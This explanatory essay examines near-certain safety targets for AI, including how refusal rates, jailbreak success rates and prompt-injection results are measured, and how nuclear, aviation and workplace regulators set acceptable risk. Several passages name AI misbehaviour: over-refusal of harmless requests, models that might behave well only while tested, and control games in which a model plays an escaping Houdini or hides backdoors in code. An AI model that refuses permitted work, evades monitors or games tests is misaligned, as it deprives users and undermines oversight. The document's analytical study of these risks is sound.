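# Near-certain safety targets for AI and how they change what developers and regulators do

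## What a near-certain safety target is

A near-certain safety target requires an artificial intelligence (AI) system to come so close to 100% safe behaviour, or to zero harm, that people read the target as a guarantee. Some targets set a pass mark, such as refusing at least 95% of forbidden questions or blocking more than 99% of a known kind of attack. Others allow no failures, or cap the yearly chance of a catastrophe at a very small number. Governments have written some of these targets into standards and orders, and AI companies have set others for themselves.

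The systems concerned are mostly large language models, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out tasks for users. A model learns its behaviour through training on vast amounts of text, and nobody can yet prove by inspecting its internals that it will never help someone poison people. Developers and regulators therefore test it by sending it hundreds or thousands of requests and reporting the percentage of bad answers.

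People who agree that AI needs safety requirements disagree about near-certain targets. Some think developers should have to show near-certainty when a failure could kill many people. Others would set the target according to the severity of the failure, as regulators do for other dangerous technologies. Still others distrust any single number and would rather have someone judge all of a developer's evidence. Much of the disagreement is about what the percentages measure.

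### Refusals, jailbreaks and classifiers

The refusal rate is the share of test requests that a model declines to answer. A high rate is desirable only when the requests are harmful. Declining harmless requests, known as over-refusal, leaves people such as students and nurses without answers they are entitled to. Testers usually include both kinds of request because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful ones.

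Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran both on Claude Opus 5 in 2026, using prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. With no added instructions, the model gave a harmless response to 96.34% of the harmful prompts and refused 0.09% of the harmless ones. A response counts as harmless if the model refuses or steers the conversation somewhere safe. In the company's consumer app, which adds a standing set of safety instructions to every conversation, the model gave harmless responses more often (98.54%) but also refused more of the harmless prompts (0.47%). The overall score averages results that varied by subject. The model scored 100% on child safety, while many of its failures came in conversations about illegal drugs and eating disorders.

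A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a single one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or computer security. Testers who try jailbreaks report an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is usually the share of harmful requests that were answered at least once, although the name suggests the share of attempts that worked. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 harmful requests 50 times, and 40 of the 5,000 attempts work, spread over 30 of the requests. The rate is 0.8% by attempts and 30% by requests.

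The number of tries therefore strongly affects the result. In one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized, a method with 392 tries at each request had scored 89%, and its rival, with one try, had scored 31%. The original researchers had concluded that the higher-scoring method was more effective. The result also depends on the choice of requests and on the grader, often another AI model, that classifies answers as harmful or not.

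Developers train models to decline dangerous requests and usually add other safeguards. Many use a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls this range of probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Some jailbreaks get past the classifier only for requests within this margin. A headline can then truthfully call the model "jailbroken", even though the answer the attacker gets, which the classifier should have blocked, does almost no damage.

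### Three quantities behind one percentage

"99% safe" could mean that the safeguards stop 99 out of 100 harmful requests, that 99 out of 100 would-be attackers lack the time or skill to succeed, or that there is a 99% chance of getting through the year without a disaster.

Most published figures are rates per request. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how often a different technique would work.

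Testers usually measure effort in hours of skilled work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, records a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the same improvement as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. In 2026 its team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

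The effort needed to jailbreak a single model also varies by subject. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* put it at around five hours for requests about biological misuse and around ten minutes for other harmful categories. A single figure quoted for a model therefore applies only to some subjects, even if the source doesn't name them.

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for instance by setting a maximum chance per year of an accident that kills a given number of people. A laboratory can test only part of what determines whether a model meets the threshold. Someone has to estimate how many people will try to misuse the model, how often they will succeed, how much its answers add to what they could find elsewhere, and how many will go through with the plan.

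For that reason, developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards, instead of estimating risk directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, uses two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, not CB-2. It did directly assess the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misaligned behaviour, but in words rather than numbers, saying the risk had risen from "very low" to "low".

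An invented example shows why one of these quantities cannot substitute for another. A classifier blocks 99% of requests for dangerous knowledge, and each attempt takes a minute, so an attacker needs about 100 minutes on average to get an answer. If the developer then suspends any account after three blocked requests, the block rate is still 99%, but the attacker needs about thirty accounts, and getting an answer may take days.

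The yearly probability of a disaster can also vary widely without any change in the classifier. Suppose people make 1,000 such attempts a year and get ten answers, and one answer in 10,000 leads to a disaster that would not otherwise have happened. The chance of a disaster is then about 0.1% a year. If the model becomes popular and attempts rise to 100,000, the chance rises to nearly 10%, even though the classifier still blocks 99% of them. If the knowledge is already in any public library, the model adds almost no risk, even without a classifier.

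TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of attacks hidden in emails, web pages and similar material succeeded in OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. The article gives the same warning about this figure, which is a share of attempts in test environments and not the probability of a breach in actual use.

### What happens when the attacker tries again

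A rate per request turns into something more worrying once the attacker can repeat the request. Let p be the chance that one attempt gets through. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, and the chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is about 10%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to show that a 1% chance grows to roughly 60% over 90 attempts. Over the 392 attempts in the comparison above, it would reach 98%. By the same formula, a developer who wants to hold a persistent attacker to a 1% chance of success over 100 attempts has to block about 99.99% of them.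 Over 1,000 attempts, the developer has to block about 99.999%.

All of this assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects the next, but neither holds in practice. For example, two models could each refuse 95% of a 300-question test. One always refuses the same 285 questions and always answers the other 15. The other refuses every question 95% of the time, more or less at random. After 100 attempts at each question, the first model has still answered only 15 of them, while the second has answered about 298 at least once.

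Real models are somewhere in between. Anthropic tested Opus 5 against prompt injection, which means hiding a malicious instruction in material that the AI reads as it works. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. By the formula, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about 67% of the scenarios, or 27 of the 40, but it did so in 13. Against the previous model, Opus 4.8, 7.03% of the attempts succeeded. At that rate, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in practically every scenario, but it did so in 23.

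An older model, Opus 4.5, shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Successes are concentrated where the model is weak, and repeated attempts where it is strong mostly fail.

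If a request has the same chance of success on every attempt, the probability that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes how the average of this probability over many requests shrinks much more slowly, following a power law. Once the average success rate is close to 100%, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the remaining failure rate by about the same factor. A mixture of easy and very hard requests can produce this pattern, because the very hard ones keep failing long after the easy ones have succeeded.

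This is only partly reassuring, because attackers learn from what the safeguards block and change their approach, so p can rise from one attempt to the next. Finding or copying a universal jailbreak immediately takes an attacker from almost no chance of success to a very good one. Developers lower p when they ban accounts or patch a weakness, and Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make an attacker easier to detect. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty. It is useful for showing why a 1% gap is not small, but not for forecasting how a particular model will perform.

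### Targets, limits and guarantees

The same number can also carry different obligations, depending on whether it is a target, a limit or a guarantee. A target is a level to aim for, and missing it means more work. A product that falls short of a limit may lose its approval or its place on the market. A guarantee is a promise that the level will be met, so any shortfall breaks it.

A requirement to block 99% of harmful requests can be treated as a target, a limit or a guarantee. A developer who treats it as a target and measures 98.5% goes back and improves the classifier. If it is a limit, 98.5% fails and 99.2% passes, and the rules allow the eight harmful requests in every thousand that still get through. People who take it as a guarantee that no harmful request will get through see each of those eight as proof that somebody misled them, even though a single miss is consistent with a 99%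 block rate.

China treats its figure as a limit. *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard for services that generate text, images and other content, requires an assessor to ask the model at least 300 questions it should refuse and 300 it should answer. A service can get 15 out of 300 wrong and still pass, but one that misses the required rates is "non-compliant".

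Anthropic offers no guarantee for its own models and writes that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible. The US government nonetheless treated one jailbreak of Fable 5 much like a broken promise. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive refused. The company replied that the jailbreak "isn't serious", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. That reply is relevant only if severity matters, but the demand, at least as Sacks described it, included no test of severity.

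The European Union leaves more to the companies. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, each developer writes its own risk-acceptance criteria, the rules for deciding whether a remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic does this in its Frontier Compliance Framework.

| Demand | What it requires | How it works |
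|---|---|---|
| China's national standard, in force since November 2025 | Refuse at least 95% of forbidden test questions and at most 5% of permitted ones | Limit on a rate per request |
| US government, June 2026 | Fix a reported bypass of Fable 5 or withdraw the model | No number; close to a guarantee |
| EU Code of Practice | Meet risk-acceptance criteria that the developer has written | Limit that the developer sets |
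| Developers' own thresholds, such as CB-1 and CB-2 | Strengthen safeguards once a model reaches a stated ability | Trigger based on capability |

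## The case for demanding near-certainty

### How rare a catastrophe would have to be

Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an event that kills 10 million people. Almost every year would pass without such an event, but over the long run the system would kill an average of 10,000 people a year. To reduce that average to one death, the developer would have to cut the annual chance to 1 in 10 million. People who want near-certain targets usually start from this calculation. The more people an accident could kill, the rarer it has to be, and for the worst accidents the tolerable chance is so small that most people would call it zero.

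Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has proposed numerical limits on the risk from AI. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, quotes him arguing that if a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year is acceptable, then an acceptable chance of human extinction lies between one in 100 million and one in a billion. That same month he asked AI companies to prove that they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control of their systems to one in a hundred million. He complained in Cumming (2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, that they instead admit to a risk of one in ten, one in five or even one in three. He repeated the one in a hundred million figure in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam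 Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he wanted the risk to be no worse than the background risk from asteroids.

By arithmetic alone, Russell's limit of a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of extinction isn't excessively strict. About 8 billion people are alive, so that chance still comes to about 80 expected deaths a year, not counting the generations who would never be born.

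His comparison with present systems is less well supported. He told Whitworth that they are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which implies a current risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. But the executives' estimates that Whitworth lists (10% from Google's Sundar Pichai, 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei) have no stated time period. A 10% risk spread over a century is about 1 in 1,000 a year. Over a decade it is about 1 in 100 a year, which would put the systems ten times further over the limit. The nuclear figure Russell starts from is also stricter than some. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives the US limit for damage to a reactor core as 1 in 10,000 a year, which is a thousand times looser.

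The comparison with nuclear power has still become popular, often without a numerical safety target. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that OpenAI's former safety lead wants "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning before each release of an advanced model. These demands concern how companies work, and a developer could meet them without estimating a probability.

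Risk analysts often define risk as the hazard, times what is exposed to it, times how vulnerable the exposed thing is. Sebastian Benthall (2026) objects to this multiplication in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. He accepts that the exposure is enormous if it includes every future human life, but he finds "AI" too imprecise a description of the hazard and thinks more mundane losses are far likelier. The objection is fair, because with a large enough exposure, any probability above zero gives an intolerable risk, and the calculation can't help a regulator tell a dangerous system from a harmless one.

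Russell concedes some of this. In the same testimony, he said that it is very difficult to put a reliable percentage on the risk of extinction, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. NDTV reports that at an AI summit in India he also asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", rather than one tiny limit for everything. His limit of one in 100 million is for the worst consequence, and doesn't determine how often a chatbot may give bad medical advice.

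### The Compton constant

Enforcing a limit on the risk of losing control of AI requires an estimate of that risk. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, wants AI companies to calculate it. PC Gamer quotes him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." He also wants several companies to agree on the method, so that the results create political pressure for safety rules.

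Engels, Tegmark and colleagues call the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control the Compton constant. The name comes from the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story they call apocryphal, he helped estimate the chance that the first nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, and supported the 1945 test because the chance was so low. They put the estimate at less than 3 in 100,000, but dev.ua puts it at slightly less than 1 in 3 million, about ninety times smaller.

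As a first step toward the AI version, the researchers had language models play four games in which one player, the Guard, tries to catch or stop another, the Houdini. In Mafia, a group of villagers looks for the killer among them. In Debate, a judge tries to find the right answer while two models argue opposite sides. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program and the Guard inspects it. In Wargames, an AI at an invented company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it. The researchers used the win rates to give each model an Elo score for each role, similar to a chess rating. They then worked out how the scores rose with the model's general ability, taken from a public ranking of chatbots.

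The games model a plan that several AI companies have considered, in which a trusted weak model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and three steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed 73% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for a final model 400 points above the first supervisor. (In chess, a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven.) Even with that number, oversight succeeded in 51.7% of cases for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure overstates how well the method works, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

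Tegmark has put the chance of losing control at 90%, according to PC Gamer, which is about the failure rate in three of the four games. The games don't support his figure as a forecast, because the researchers told the models to misbehave and, as they point out, role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. Other experts' estimates cited in the paper range from a negligible chance to loss of control as the default outcome.

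The constant describes one gamble, and the paper goes on to ask what happens if people keep gambling. Let p be the Compton constant and τ the time between gambles, and suppose that losing control once means losing it for good. The chance of still being in control after a time t is then

(1 − p)^(t/τ)

which is the formula for an attacker who keeps trying, seen from the defender's side. Setting it to one half gives the "control half-life", τ × log(½) / log(1 − p). With one gamble a year and p at 10%, the half-life is 6.6 years. At 1% it is 69 years, and at Russell's one in 100 million it is about 69 million years. A 1% risk that might look bearable once is therefore hard to defend as a habit. The formula also gives regulators something to do other than shrink p, because halving the number of gambles doubles the half-life.

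None of this brings anyone close to checking Russell's limit. A method that returns failure rates of 50% to 90% from games can't distinguish a risk of one in 100 million from one in 100,000. The limit can't be enforced if nobody can measure the risk, because a developer can declare that it meets the limit and a regulator can't show otherwise.

Russell's answer is to put the burden of proof on the developer. He told Whitworth that AI more powerful than humans would be like a plane that the whole world boards and that never lands, and that nobody should board unless they are "absolutely sure that everyone has done their job". Under that rule, if nobody can check whether a system meets the limit, no developer can prove compliance, so no developer may release the system. The rule is then a ban until the science improves, whatever number it contains. Russell would probably accept that description,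 since in October 2025 he signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until someone can do it safely. People who oppose such a ban have little reason to accept the numerical limit.

### One success is enough

Security engineers make a similar demand without citing extinction risk. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", is suspicious of products that claim to protect AI agents by catching "95% of attacks". He writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade", and he has since said the same of 99%.

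A 95% block rate understates the danger because attackers search for an attack among the 5% that get through, rather than picking at random. Once they find one, they keep using it or pass it on, as with a universal jailbreak. Because one working attack is enough, the defender has to stop them all.

Both sides could cite events from 2026. In June, Willison (2026) described a challenge in which 2,000 people sent a total of 6,000 emails to an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. Willison took this as a sign that AI companies' training was making such attacks much harder, but added that 6,000 failed attempts did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

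The next case was the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions before they run. Anthropic reported in August that an outside firm had made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in this mode and that none had succeeded. The company made auto mode the default for most customers. Within weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack that he said worked 80% of the time (Willison, 2026). In some runs Claude noticed the intrusion and tried to shut it down, but the classifier blocked Claude's attempt. A reader pointed out, and Willison agreed, that the attack wasn't strictly prompt injection, so the earlier result may well have been accurate, but it covered only the attacks the firm had thought to try.

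Willison wants developers to build systems in which a successful attack can't do much, rather than push 99% up to 99.99%. One example is CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind that splits the work between two models. TechSpot explains that the first plans what to do but never sees the emails or documents, while the second reads them but has no tools, so fooling it gives an attacker no power to act. A conventional program tracks where each piece of data came from and can stop a risky step or ask the user. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed the design after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

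OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, follows a similar principle. It uses fixed rules to restrict the network requests that could carry a user's data out. Malicious instructions can still reach ChatGPT, but they can't change these rules. The company's security chief said the mode removes some functionality and isn't for everyone. So for this one kind of harm, customers can get something close to certainty if they give up some features.

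Whether one success is enough depends on what it gets the attacker. Leaking a password once can be irreversible, while one answer to a forbidden question usually helps with only one of a project's many steps. The alternative to auto mode matters too. Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid developers in which people asked to approve the agent's actions refused a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode would have caught 89%. Willison grants that the classifier is better than a tired human, but he advises against relying on it where an attack could do irreversible damage, so his failing grade reflects the severity of the damage as well as the percentages.

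### Lines that are hard to bargain away

Rehberger also worries that AI companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. He calls this "normalization of deviance," a phrase the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to help explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. People skip a precaution, nothing goes wrong, and they come to regard skipping it as normal.

A fixed line is supposed to prevent this drift. Managers can relax a judgement a little at every launch, each time for a decent reason, and nobody can say when the standard changed. If the rule is "above this number, no release", they have to break or rewrite it to release a system over the limit, and other people can see them do so. Russell has long favoured such lines, backed by penalties that could threaten a company's existence. "If you violate the red lines, your company is at risk", he said, according to Fortune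 (2023).

The companies have since tried to set their own limits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that by June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came near certain red lines, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors did. The index's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". They want Anthropic to restore its pledge and replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and they ask OpenAI for thresholds that outsiders can measure and enforce. The retreat happened regardless of the reviewers' opinion of it, but they aren't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panellists, including Russell,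 share its concerns.

The pledges are awkward evidence for the commitment argument because they set clear limits, and four companies loosened those limits once keeping them required sacrifices. Russell's own account of the industry explains why. One chief executive told him that no company can pull out of the race alone and that only a government could stop it. A numerical safety target would have been just as easy to loosen. The written pledges did make the retreat visible, which has some value because outsiders can hardly document the weakening of an unwritten standard.

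If developers keep to a safety limit mainly because outsiders enforce it, the limit may not need to be a number. In September 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna proposed a federal agency modelled on those for nuclear power and aircraft. Developers would have to get their containment measures certified in advance, including a way to switch the system off, and Khanna (2026) wants criminal penalties for anyone who releases a model without the certificate. That requirement would be hard to bargain away, but the agency would still have to decide how much evidence is enough for a certificate, and the argument would move there.

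Supporters also expect a strict numerical limit to force investment in safety. Russell hopes that a pause in the AI boom would let developers redirect the technology towards systems they can show to be safe, and a limit that current systems can't meet would push them in the same direction. Civil engineering shows that research can make a dangerous technology very safe. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. But this example doesn't show that a numerical limit prompted the research, and a company facing a pass mark might find it cheaper to raise its score than to make its product safer.

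### Proving that a system is safe

The bridge example comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), in which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a plan for producing the proof that the limits require. The paper's seventeen authors include Russell, Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI. They consider testing alone inadequate because testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Later that year, Russell reviewed the companies' safety work. In a comment that AI for Less Suffering reproduces, he said that none of the work gave a quantitative guarantee and that no such guarantee seemed possible while AI consisted of "giant black boxes".

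The proposed alternative has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including the uncertainty in that description. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* uses the world model to check whether the AI meets the specification, and issues a certificate that others can audit. The certificate may be a proof that the system always complies or an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. Where neither is possible, the certificate can be an estimate of that limit that becomes more reliable with more computing power.

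For an AI that designs drugs, the specification could cap how harmful a proposed molecule may be, and the world model would predict what the molecule does in the body. The verifier would then approve a design only if it could prove that the harm stayed under the cap. Without the world model, the verifier could check the molecule's formula but not its effect on the patient. The AI that proposes the molecules can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each proposal without examining how the AI produced it.

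Much depends on the quality of the world model and the specification, and the paper ranks the options for each. World models range from none, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to models that human experts have fully audited or that someone has formally derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the gut feelings of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want in any situation. Engineers already write usable specifications for narrow jobs, such as keeping a robot from hitting things. For a chatbot that should never give harmful advice, they would need a definition of harm, which people disagree about, and a model of what a stranger will do with the advice.

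The standard objection is that the proof holds only for the modelled world and the written specification. A verifier can certify a drug as harmless in a model that leaves out the liver. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that the world model should include its own chance of being wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a proved guarantee holds in the real world for n steps with a probability of at least

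(1 − ε)^n

This shows how much the programme has to deliver. With ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99.9% over 1,000 steps but only about 37% over a million. For a system that takes 1,000 steps a day, meeting Russell's target of one in 100 million a year would require an ε of about 3 in 100 trillion. Somebody would also have to justify that figure, which raises the original measurement problem again.

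They also reply that an AI able to carry out elaborate plans against humanity must predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. That seems right, but the verifier needs a model that people can check, and the paper admits that it may be impossible to build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. It suggests proving the system safe for every way a person might plausibly act. This avoids having to predict what people will do, but a system held to that standard may not be allowed to do much. Their last and most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least puts those assumptions in writing, where others can challenge them.

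Two years on, the central component remained a research goal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents world models that are both learned and open to formal checking as a vision for future agents. It cites early work in which researchers learned world models with measurable error and used such models to improve an agent's behaviour with a guarantee that it stays safe. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review drawing on 163 works, Yu (2026) warns against inferring safety from accurate predictions, because mistakes can also enter through the system's observations, memory, planning or how it carries out actions. A system that keeps learning may then build those mistakes into its next update.

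## How nuclear, aviation and workplace regulators decide what risk to accept

Regulators have licensed reactors and airliners for decades without proof that either is safe. They use very small risk figures, which people who want strict limits on AI often quote. But most of these figures guide regulators' judgement, and few are limits that anyone checks directly.

### Nuclear power in the United States

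Congress required "adequate protection" of the public in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 but never defined it. For two decades, regulators imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and insisted on several separate barriers, which engineers call defence in depth. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, no method for calculating the risk of an ordinary reactor existed until 1975. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 then put the commission under pressure to explain how safe reactors needed to be.

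In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its safety goals on the risks that people already run. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to the average risk of dying in an accident for people living within one mile, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer for people within ten miles. Later guidance converts these percentages into yearly chances of 1 in 2 million for an early death and 1 in 500,000 for a fatal cancer. Those limits correspond to yearly death rates of about 1 in 2,000 from other accidents and about 1 in 500 from cancer.

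Engineers cannot design a pump to meet a limit expressed as a fraction of the cancer rate, so the NRC also uses figures for the reactor itself. Severe core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate should happen less than once in 100,000 years. The second figure follows from the first if the containment building fails in one out of ten core-damage accidents.

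The commission had originally proposed limiting the chance of a "large release" to 1 in a million a year. Its staff spent years trying to define the term, but gave up in 1993 after concluding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to support.

The NRC doesn't use the 1 in 10,000 figure as a limit, although Engels and colleagues, who proposed the Compton constant, called it a US limit. In 1990 the commissioners decided that the calculations were too uncertain for such figures to serve as "licensing standards or requirements". The staff use them to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough and whether a safety improvement is worth demanding. A plant whose calculated risk is above 1 in 10,000 can still run, but the NRC expects any changes the owner proposes under the agency's risk-based procedure to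 lower the risk or leave it unchanged.

The NRC kept this position in 2026, when it finished Part 53, a set of rules for new types of reactor. Applicants must choose a measure of overall risk, but they don't have to use the 1986 goals. An NRC official had deleted numerical limits from the draft because the goals are meant for the industry as a whole, not for individual plants. When a member of the public asked for a number, the NRC (2026) declined to put one in the rule. It wrote elsewhere in its replies that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough".

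The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises the rule for still not giving developers a clear standard, and predicts that most will fall back on the established benchmarks as a precaution. The institute is a pro-nuclear think tank that wants reactors built faster. A clearer standard could help with that, because a company that knows the required number also knows when it has met it.

### Civil aviation

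Aircraft regulators start from individual failures. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for makers of large aeroplanes, sorts failures into five classes by how much harm they would do. Failures in the two mildest classes have no effect on safety or only minor effects, such as a little extra work for the crew. Failures in the other three must be rarer the more harm they would do.

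| Class of failure | What it could do | How rare it must be | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Make the crew's work much harder, perhaps injure passengers | May happen several times across a number of aircraft of the type | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Overload the crew, or kill or seriously injure a few people | May happen a few times in the life of the whole fleet | 1 in 10 million |
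| Catastrophic | Kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Not expected in the life of the whole fleet | 1 in a billion |

The FAA calls the last requirement "extremely improbable". European guidance uses the same figure, one in a billion, as its upper limit, according to Sassofia (2024), a training company.

Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit has surprisingly rough origins. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains that in the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flying hours. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, that was four per 10 million hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one per 10 million. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the final step, which assumes that a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives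 each failure a limit of one accident per billion hours.

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure comes from taking a target four times better than the 1970s safety record and dividing it by 100, a round guess at the number of such failures an aircraft could have. The limit is less demanding than it sounds because it applies to each failure separately. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, flies 75 million hours in all. A particular catastrophic failure that only just meets the limit has about a 7% chance of ever happening in that fleet. If all 100 only just meet it, the expected number of accidents is seven or eight.

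Besides setting a numerical target, the FAA requires the manufacturer to assume that each part will fail, however reliable it is, and to show that the failure wouldn't be catastrophic. It also treats several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. For example, if a single burst pipe could disable both a main system and its backup, the FAA counts the loss of both as one failure.

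The FAA exempts some equipment, such as evacuation slides and emergency lighting, from probability estimates because the chance of needing it depends on too many things to calculate. The agency instead requires specific design features or reliability demonstrations, and considers that acceptable for safety.

### Britain's three bands

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates most workplaces, from building sites to chemical works. It developed its approach for nuclear power and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The framework has three bands. A yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally intolerable. A risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

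The bands determine how much an operator has to prove. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where a major chemical accident could happen, tells inspectors that an intolerable risk must be reduced almost regardless of cost. In the middle band, operators have to make a case specific to their site, and higher risks require more detail. In the lowest band, they can usually point to established good practice if it is up to date and fits the site.

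ALARP means that an operator must keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose 5,000 people live near a chemical works and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there, which amounts to one expected death every 20 years. A new valve would halve the risk for 20 years, preventing half a death on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the valve is worth £1 million. An operator who can buy it for £1.5 million should still do so, because the cost isn't grossly out of proportion to the benefit. If it costs £50 million, the operator can refuse. No fixed ratio defines when a cost is grossly disproportionate, so inspectors and operators argue about it.

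This duty probably does more to keep workers safe than the upper limit does. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* puts the average British worker's yearly risk of a fatal accident at less than 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the level that HSE calls intolerable. Many of those workers have office jobs, so the average understates the risk in heavy industry, but the limit can't be what keeps most of them safe.

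HSE doesn't claim that its numbers suit every danger. In its earlier document on nuclear risk, it noted that other industries had adopted the approach without the same limits, partly because people accept some risks more readily than others. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises how industry has used the bands. HSE still refers its inspectors to the framework, and ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, calls it the heart of its own decision-making.

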